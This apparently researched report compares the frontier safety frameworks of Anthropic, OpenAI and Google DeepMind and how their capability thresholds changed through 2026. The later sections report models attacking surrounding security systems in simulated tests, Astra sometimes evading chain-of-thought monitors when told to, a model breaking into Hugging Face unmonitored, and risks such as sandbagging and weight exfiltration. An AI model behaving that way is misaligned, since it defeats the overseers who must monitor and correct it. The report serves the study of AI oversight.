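Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. To cross it under version 3.3, a model must let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so a developer can't excuse a new model by pointing out that last year's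 model already gave similar help.

Replacing a world-class specialist is a higher bar than giving significant help, but the potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that makes moderately destructive new weapons feasible could therefore cross only the new threshold, while a model that gives useful but incomplete help toward a much worse weapon could cross only the old one.

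### What "double the rate of progress" means

A model crosses the automated research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic determines that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI systems are doing the research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one year.

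Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows nine-fold (3 × 3), and a second year at the same rate brings the total to 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years of growth into one, so effective compute would have to grow about 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

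This standard is demanding, especially if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. If computing power still grows three-fold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within a year to reach 81-fold growth. That would take three years at the normal rate, so algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

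Anthropic has changed its definition of the normal rate twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic found that some readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and rewrote it. Version 3.1 compared the actual rate with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.

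Under that definition, AI could count as doubling the rate of progress even if progress were no faster than before. Suppose growth has been nine-fold a year, but the supply of chips stops growing, so that people working without AI would achieve only three-fold growth a year from better algorithms. If AI tools contribute another factor of three, total growth stays at nine-fold. That is double the rate expected without AI, because it amounts to two three-fold increases a year instead of one.

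In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic excluded such cases. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, that requires 81-fold growth. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make AI research faster and the resulting systems make it faster still. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the overall trend will most likely continue.

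The argument holds only if the slowdown lasts. If the chip supply recovered in the example, growth could jump from nine-fold to 27-fold a year, with AI responsible for a third of the progress, and still fall short of the 81-fold threshold. Heavy dependence on AI research can therefore go unnoticed while the overall pace is steady, and a developer would probably want to know about it well before growth reached the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

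A second, smaller change concerns how likely further acceleration must be. Version 3.1 required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, though Anthropic can still cross it on a forecast, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, quoting a company filing, that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

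### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The promise to delay remains in an appendix, where it depends on what competitors are doing. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

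These commitments do not cover the situation that worried Anthropic most when it rewrote the policy, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no significant lead to give up and no well-protected rival to match. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, and in version 3.1 it added explicitly that it remains free to do so, but neither statement is a promise to pause.

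The conditions are also hard to verify. To know whether it has a lead, Anthropic would need to know what its competitors have built but not released. It concedes that it will often have to use its best judgement. Two companies of similar strength could each honestly conclude that they have no lead, and both continue.

### Reports, public goals and approval

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months instead of committing to fixed safeguards for future models. Each report covers the capabilities of Anthropic's models, the protections in place, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also state in the report whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding industry standard.

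The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and the development plans that follow from it. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risk already coming from other companies, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its public mission, must also approve the report. This rule is useful because every developer can make that argument at the same time. Each of five companies, for example, could correctly say that the other four would create most of the danger without it.

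Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, though since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review regardless. Anthropic has sometimes done more than required. METR received a private version of the August 2026 report, along with extensive unpublished data, and published its disagreement about the early-warning threshold.

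Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal that the company set in February 2026 and declared complete in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of bounties run between April and September.

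A specific goal with a date makes it possible to tell whether the company did what it said. But Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Anthropic would have had to disclose a missed goal in the next Risk Report, but missing it would not have stopped a model's release.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

Anthropic withdrew its original commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, The Indian Express called the change a dramatic shift and reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was at least as good.

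In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi makes a more detailed criticism. He argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that withdrawing them made it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic's next promise, whether or not the original ones were wise. He credits the company with announcing the change before breaking the commitment in practice. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, argued for the new approach. Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

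In a companion post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can revise it at any time, and its central standard, a "strong argument", has no fixed meaning, so readers have to trust the company's judgement. He also points out that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so if the company does less than it recommends, it is not doing enough by its own standard.

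Anthropic would accept much of that last point, since it defends the rewrite by arguing that no single company can do enough. The two sides disagree about what a promise to stop would achieve. If Anthropic paused and its competitors did not, the benefit would depend on whether the pause slowed the field, shamed others into pausing, or sent its customers to less careful companies. Neither side has direct evidence, because no leading developer has tried a long pause alone.

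The collective-action argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A company that stops training for a year might lose its position, and Anthropic is probably right that it could not reach SL5 by itself. But Anthropic also adopted ASL-3 unilaterally, and meeting it proved manageable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which suggests that one company's commitments can influence the others. The difficulty of the highest levels does not explain why Anthropic needed to weaken every commitment below them.

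Poor evaluation science is a separate defense of Anthropic's position, but it is only a reason to choose a threshold's consequences carefully and doesn't show that they should be milder. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a mandatory pause might stop a harmless model, but it might equally be the only thing that stops a dangerous one.

Anthropic's leadership still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Such a law would directly address the collective-action problem, because a company that slowed down would know that its domestic competitors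 had to do the same.

Anthropic has also slowed down without any rule requiring it. Besides the 14-day wait before new models can work on their successors, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, The Straits Times reported. This supports its claim that it would consider pausing voluntarily. But a six-week delay at a time that suited the company is much less burdensome than the open-ended delay its old policy could have required.

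### Did the thresholds loosen as models approached them?

A second charge is that Anthropic moved its thresholds when its models came close to them. The best evidence for this is the AI research threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate entry-level research, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the most immediate misalignment risks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. By version 3.1 there was no threshold for entry-level research, and a model crossed the AI research threshold only if it could replace the entire research staff or help double the pace of progress.

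Anthropic kept the safeguard that went with the old threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it did not want to rely on subjective judgements about entry-level research. The new threshold for misaligned AI, which a model with only moderate autonomy can cross, calls for a similar argument. Anthropic now expects to make that argument, whereas before it was required to.

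Other revisions fit the charge less well. Version 2.1 added a weapons threshold, and version 3.3 lowered the amount of damage that a novel weapon must be able to cause. Even the July 2026 change to the definition of doubled progress partly restored a comparison with past rates from version 3.0. Anthropic decided within four months that it had met the stricter definition, which would have been unlikely if its only aim in July had been to avoid crossing the threshold.

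Timing alone can't show whether a company revised its thresholds in good faith or to avoid being bound by them, because in either case it would make most of its changes when its models came near them. An honest company discovers only then that a definition is ambiguous, or that the ability it describes is less dangerous than it seemed, and a company trying to avoid its thresholds could give the same reasons.

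A better safeguard would be to separate the people who set a threshold from those who would lose out if a model crossed it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but the policy does not give it a veto over a new definition. Anthropic could also keep applying the old definition for a fixed period after each change and publish both results, so that outsiders could see whether the change affected the result for any particular model.

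## OpenAI's thresholds and how they changed

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. The second version made one important threshold easier for a model to cross, made others much harder, and removed the threshold for self-replication. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the framework's highest level to a model for the first time, though it had expected to update the framework before doing so.

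### Four grades, with and without safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. Testers graded each model twice in every category, first without safeguards and then on the same tests with safeguards on. The first round included versions of the model specially trained for the misuse in question.

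| Grade | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| Medium or below, safeguards on | Deploy the model and keep developing it |
| High, safeguards on | Keep developing it, but not deploy it |
| Critical, safeguards on | Neither, apart from work to make it safer |
| High or critical, safeguards off | Continue only with security hardened against theft |

OpenAI planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy allowed a four-fold increase.

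The lowest level of the autonomy category covered models that take single steps when told to. A model rated medium could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by completing a paid task on a freelancing website. A model rated high could do open-ended machine learning work in OpenAI's own code, well enough to be a significant step toward improving itself. A model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steal its own weights past the security then in place, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power.

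OpenAI described these levels as speculative, but they limited autonomy more directly than anything in the current framework. If a model could replicate itself and the safeguards did not lower its grade to "high", OpenAI had to stop developing it.

OpenAI later acknowledged a weakness in the two-grade system when it called rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model a flawed approach. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test made of them and get a low grade, but an attacker who finds a phrasing the testers did not try will still get the full capability.

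### Capability first, safeguards second

In the 2025 version, adding safeguards no longer lowers a model's level. OpenAI first determines the model's capabilities in a Capabilities Report, then decides in a separate Safeguards Report whether the protections are good enough. It dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions. High now means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. Critical means it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

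The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this structure more sensible than the old one and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little. The objection seems right, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a pass mark for each one but does not publish the pass marks in advance. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both be sufficient, depending on who judges them.

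OpenAI also set five criteria that a danger must meet to be tracked. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for setting a threshold. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "Research Category", a danger that OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. Because the criteria require a danger to be measurable, one that nobody yet knows how to test for gets no threshold, however severe it might be.

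OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its usage rules against political manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to do part of the work but argued that OpenAI still has to do its own. He cited the old definition of critical persuasion, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

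His objection is strongest for persuasion inside the company. One of the sample tests in the 2023 version checked whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights to a new location, and advertising rules would not help with that. The 2025 version still partly covers this concern, since its description of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, but long-range autonomy is also a Research Category.

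### Autonomy loses its threshold

OpenAI split the old autonomy category into parts, and self-improvement kept its own thresholds. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out without human direction a long series of actions leading to something like a major cyberattack, became a Research Category, as did autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI said its account of how these two abilities would lead to severe harm was not mature enough for closer scrutiny. Anthropic had done something similar six months earlier when it downgraded its replication threshold to a checkpoint.

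OpenAI lists planned responses to risks in its Research Categories. For long-range autonomy, it plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. For sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), testers should either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. For replication, OpenAI lists only making it a tracked category, and it names no level of ability at which it would have to do so.

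Other thresholds moved as well.

| Critical threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across all software projects | Does so in many hardened, critical systems | Easier to cross |
| Biological and chemical | Includes helping anyone at all to make a known weapon | Leaves this out | Harder to cross |
| AI research | Does research with no human help | Outperforms human researchers, or speeds progress up five-fold | Harder to cross |
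| Replication | Survives and copies itself with minimal instruction | None | Removed |

The criticism that OpenAI loosened its thresholds is fair for self-improvement and replication, but the cybersecurity change made the framework stricter. Cybersecurity is also the area in which a model first reached Critical.

### What counts as self-improvement

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is met when a model gives every researcher as much help as a mid-career engineer would, measured against those researchers' "2024 baseline". Help that staff have since come to take for granted therefore still counts. At this level, the framework's table requires only stronger security. OpenAI treats High as an early milestone by which it should have made real progress on the safety research and security it will need later.

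OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher several days. This claim concerns single tasks, whereas the High threshold concerns the effect on a whole research staff.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is met when a model causes a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI requires a halt in development if either indicator is met.

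OpenAI fears that at such a pace new dangers would appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them. It says the threshold is still some way off. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

### How much progress passes first

The lagging indicator can be met only after progress has reached five times its 2024 speed. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of that pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

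| Time at the faster pace | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | Generations of models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20 weeks | 1 |
| 3 months | 1 year 3 months | about 3 |
| 6 months | 2 years 6 months | about 6½ |
| 7 months | 2 years 11 months | about 7½ |

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the figure at roughly three years. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps straight from the normal pace to five times that pace. Those assumptions give two and a half years, so three is a little high. Taking "several" to mean three, which is also a natural reading, would give 15 months.

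In another way, the estimate is too low, because research would probably speed up gradually. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from normal to five-fold over a year. It would average three times normal, so the field would make three years of progress before the six months begin. By the time the indicator fires, 18 months after the climb started, the field would have made five and a half years of progress. That is four years more than it would have made at the normal pace, which is a lot to discover afterward. The post also predicts that the pace will keep rising beyond five-fold, which would add more.

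OpenAI's threshold is a five-fold speed-up in progress, while Anthropic's is two-fold. In the example, progress reaches double speed after three months and five-fold speed after twelve. But Anthropic's standard also takes time to observe. A full year at double speed produces two years of progress, not much less than the two and a half years produced by six months at five-fold speed. The thresholds also use different baselines, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

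Anthropic's lower figure has a different advantage, which is that it leaves a developer more time to build safeguards for the next model. If the developer takes a month to decide what to do once the pace of progress has doubled, two months' worth of normal progress happens in that time, compared with five months' worth at five-fold speed.

OpenAI could reply that it does not intend to wait for the lagging indicator. The leading indicator may be met first, and the framework already requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The LessWrong post dismisses the leading indicator because a model that outperforms the best human researchers is already dangerous. The forecasting rule is a better answer, and it makes the three-year figure a worst case. But OpenAI does not describe how it would make the forecast or how confident it would have to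 be, so an outsider could not show that the company should have forecast Critical.

### Terms that nobody has defined

Several terms in the self-improvement threshold have no working definition. OpenAI gives one example of a generation but no way to decide whether a later pair of models is equally far apart. A company could also measure a generation's length from the end of training, the announcement or the release, and get different answers. There is also no test for identifying a superhuman research scientist.

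The LessWrong post also objects that a five-fold speedup lasting a few months might already be within the measurement error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how long the methods used in a model's initial training take to double in efficiency. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a three-fold range on what the post calls the best-measured trend.

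That goes slightly too far. If someone estimated the pace before and after the change, with independent errors of that size, a true five-fold speedup would usually appear as anywhere from two-fold to eleven-fold. The company would probably notice that research had become faster, but could not tell a five-fold speedup from a three-fold one. In practice, the second estimate would be worse than the first because it would use only a few months of data.

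The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. The post concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. A number would still be much harder to reinterpret under pressure than "superhuman", though testers would need many tasks of that length and reliable figures for how long people take to do them.

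### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership has the final say on thresholds and safeguards and may decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. It also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

OpenAI's commitment to outside testing is one of the clearest places where its Preparedness Framework weakened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its capability tests. In the 2025 version, it promises to work with outsiders on testing a model only if it thinks the model warrants this, and then only "when available and feasible".

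According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. The gap matters because self-improvement has the vaguest threshold, and because a halt there would stop the work that the company's future models depend on.

OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This will give outsiders a much better view of whether the safeguards work, but it does not by itself give them a say in whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,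 has argued that voluntary frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards, possibly with outside auditors.

### When a rival releases first

The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. The LessWrong post calls this an escape hatch, but to use it OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

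The last condition may not require much. Suppose a rival's model blocks 20 of every 100 attempts at misuse and OpenAI's blocks 99. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they blocked only 50 and still be more protective than the rival, although 50 times as many attempts would get through. Whether the overall risk rose would depend on how many of the people behind those attempts would otherwise have used the rival's model. That is hard to know, and under the clause OpenAI makes the estimate itself.

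The requirement to announce the change is more valuable, because other companies and governments would at least find out. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose this. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore lower OpenAI's standard without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing a change.

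Anthropic argued for some flexibility in 2026 because strict safeguards at one company achieve little if the same capability is freely available elsewhere. OpenAI's version is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite, since it applies only after a rival has released a model with that capability.

### Misaligned models inside the company

In the framework's table, cybersecurity is the only area where High capability requires safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards must be in place before large-scale internal deployment, but the wording leaves it unclear when this requirement applies.

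The column that lists safeguards would require them for any model that is High in cybersecurity, without further conditions. The neighboring column, which explains the danger, describes models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Someone could infer that a model without long-range autonomy does not pose this danger and so does not need the safeguards.

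The stricter reading fits the rest of the document better. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked area, and it accepts a lack of autonomous ability as one of the arguments in such a report. A developer whose model is skilled but not autonomous could therefore comply with the stricter reading with little effort, by testing the model's autonomy and recording the result. Under the looser reading, the developer would not have to make any such argument until someone had established that the model was autonomous, and the framework sets no threshold for autonomy.

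The question became practical in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The question has become less pressing since the Hugging Face incident that July, because OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which its frontier models use tools. But the company adopted this practice after the incident, and the ambiguous sentence is still in the text.

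### Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had come to this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

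OpenAI acted sooner than its framework strictly required. The framework calls for extra safeguards once a model has reached Critical or the company forecasts that it will, and "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than either. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, limited the model's network and tool access, and strengthened the protection of its weights.

OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first tried a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious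 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

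These results are impressive, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems. OpenAI's full investigation may have covered more. If it did not, the company interpreted a vague term cautiously, whereas critics of vague thresholds fear that companies will interpret them leniently. OpenAI could more easily have argued that Astra had not met the first condition under the 2023 wording, which required attacks across all software projects.

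Because of the designation, most customers received a version trained to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of testers had access to the full abilities. A program for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI's automatic checks can also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

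The designation's effects on training are harder to separate from those of the July incident. The two-week pause was a response to the incident. Once new security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, four days before the designation, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, the company had also begun to encrypt saved copies of models like Astra and to require them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them.

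At this stage, OpenAI used evidence about propensity to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. In simulated tests without the models' usual safeguards, which tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was therefore relying on both Astra's better behavior and monitoring that Astra could evade more easily than Sol could if it ever misbehaved.

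The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI halted part of the work but continued whatever met its new security requirements, and in September it declared the safeguards sufficient. It described those safeguards in a series of posts, but the framework itself illustrates only what High requires. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model", but it did not. Because OpenAI did not write down a Critical standard in advance, outsiders cannot check whether Astra met one.

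### The revision still to come

On August 18, between the warning and the designation, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It said it needed an approach that went beyond the current text. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and reported Pachocki's explanation that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated it.

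OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, and the April 2025 framework remains current. OpenAI still linked to that framework when it designated Astra. Its practice now goes beyond the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and a review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

OpenAI's other published rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Manipulation resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025, and loss of control overlaps with the replication and undermining of safeguards that it left as Research Categories. OpenAI wrote this framework to meet specific legal obligations, so regulators' requirements have brought back into its formal rules some of the dangers it had decided not to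 track under its own.

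## Google DeepMind's thresholds and how they changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the April version, 3.1, was still the newest on the company's list in late September 2026. Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model against version 3.1's thresholds in October and does not appear to have replaced that version since.

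### How Google derives a threshold

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). The CCL is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to harm in those ways.

For example, if making a certain weapon takes five steps and a small group can already manage three, the CCL is the ability to get the group through the other two. A better equipped group that can manage four needs less help, so the level depends on which group Google has in mind. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google specifies people with low to medium resources. It measures the model's help against a world without generative AI, much as Anthropic uses the models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons.

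The method gives a clear answer only if everyone agrees on what counts as severe harm. OpenAI gives figures for this, but Google does not.

### Alert thresholds

Google tests how close a model is to each CCL with "early warning evaluations". In these tests, it tries to give the model the scaffolding and computing power that people would use in practice. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

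The faster models improve, the further below the CCL the alert needs to be. Take a hypothetical test on which the CCL corresponds to a score of 80. If scores rise by five points a month and Google carries out a full assessment every four months, the alert has to go off at about 60. If scores rise by ten points a month, it has to go off at about 40. Google says it may test more often or move the alert when progress speeds up. But its glossary describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which is enough only if progress is slow or assessments are frequent.

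Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version if new capabilities could undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable, but it doesn't promise a fixed interval between assessments. It may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided it would consider the risk acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

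When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model was still quite far from the CCL, the plan could add further assessments under version 3.0. Under version 3.1, it may instead update the alert threshold. This is sometimes reasonable, because an alert that goes off for every new model is useless. But Google can now decide that an alert was premature after seeing which model set it off, and the framework does not require it to publish the old and new thresholds.

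### From autonomy to stealth

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. At the time, Google DeepMind (2024) considered existing models incapable of posing these risks, and aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

The second version began to address deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says the framework covers both misuse and deceptive alignment and includes strategies for detecting and monitoring the latter. Google DeepMind (2025) also began recommending a security level for each CCL.

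The third version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) no longer had a separate domain for autonomy. It set out two provisional levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning reasoning about what would help a model achieve a goal. At Level 1, a model understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google suggested automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought as a remedy. At Level 2, Google could not rule out the danger even with that monitoring, and it proposed only further research. Google called both levels illustrative and set no rule for when the risk would be acceptable.

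It did attach rules to the CCLs for AI research, including the requirement for a safety case before large internal deployments. The reasons Flynn and colleagues gave were that a model at these levels might take actions nobody had directed, and that the company would probably be using it to develop and deploy other models. The same version added a CCL for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

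In version 3.1, Google made Level 1 a formal threshold with almost the same definition and removed Level 2. All three developers have now removed or downgraded their original autonomy thresholds. Google and Anthropic each have a newer threshold that depends partly on whether a model can evade oversight.

### The current levels for AI research and misalignment

Version 3.1 has three levels in this area. The first is a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a new kind of threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe".

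| Level | A model reaches it if | Before release or high-risk internal use | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stealth and situational awareness** (TCL) | Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, or the harmful tendencies very unlikely | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| **Acceleration level 1** (CCL) | Its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case | Level 3 on RAND's scale |
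| **Automation level 1** (CCL) | It can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Same as for acceleration | Level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt |

None of these levels stops a model's training, whereas OpenAI's Critical level can. Google must judge that the model's weights are adequately secured, but it needs a safety case only for deployment.

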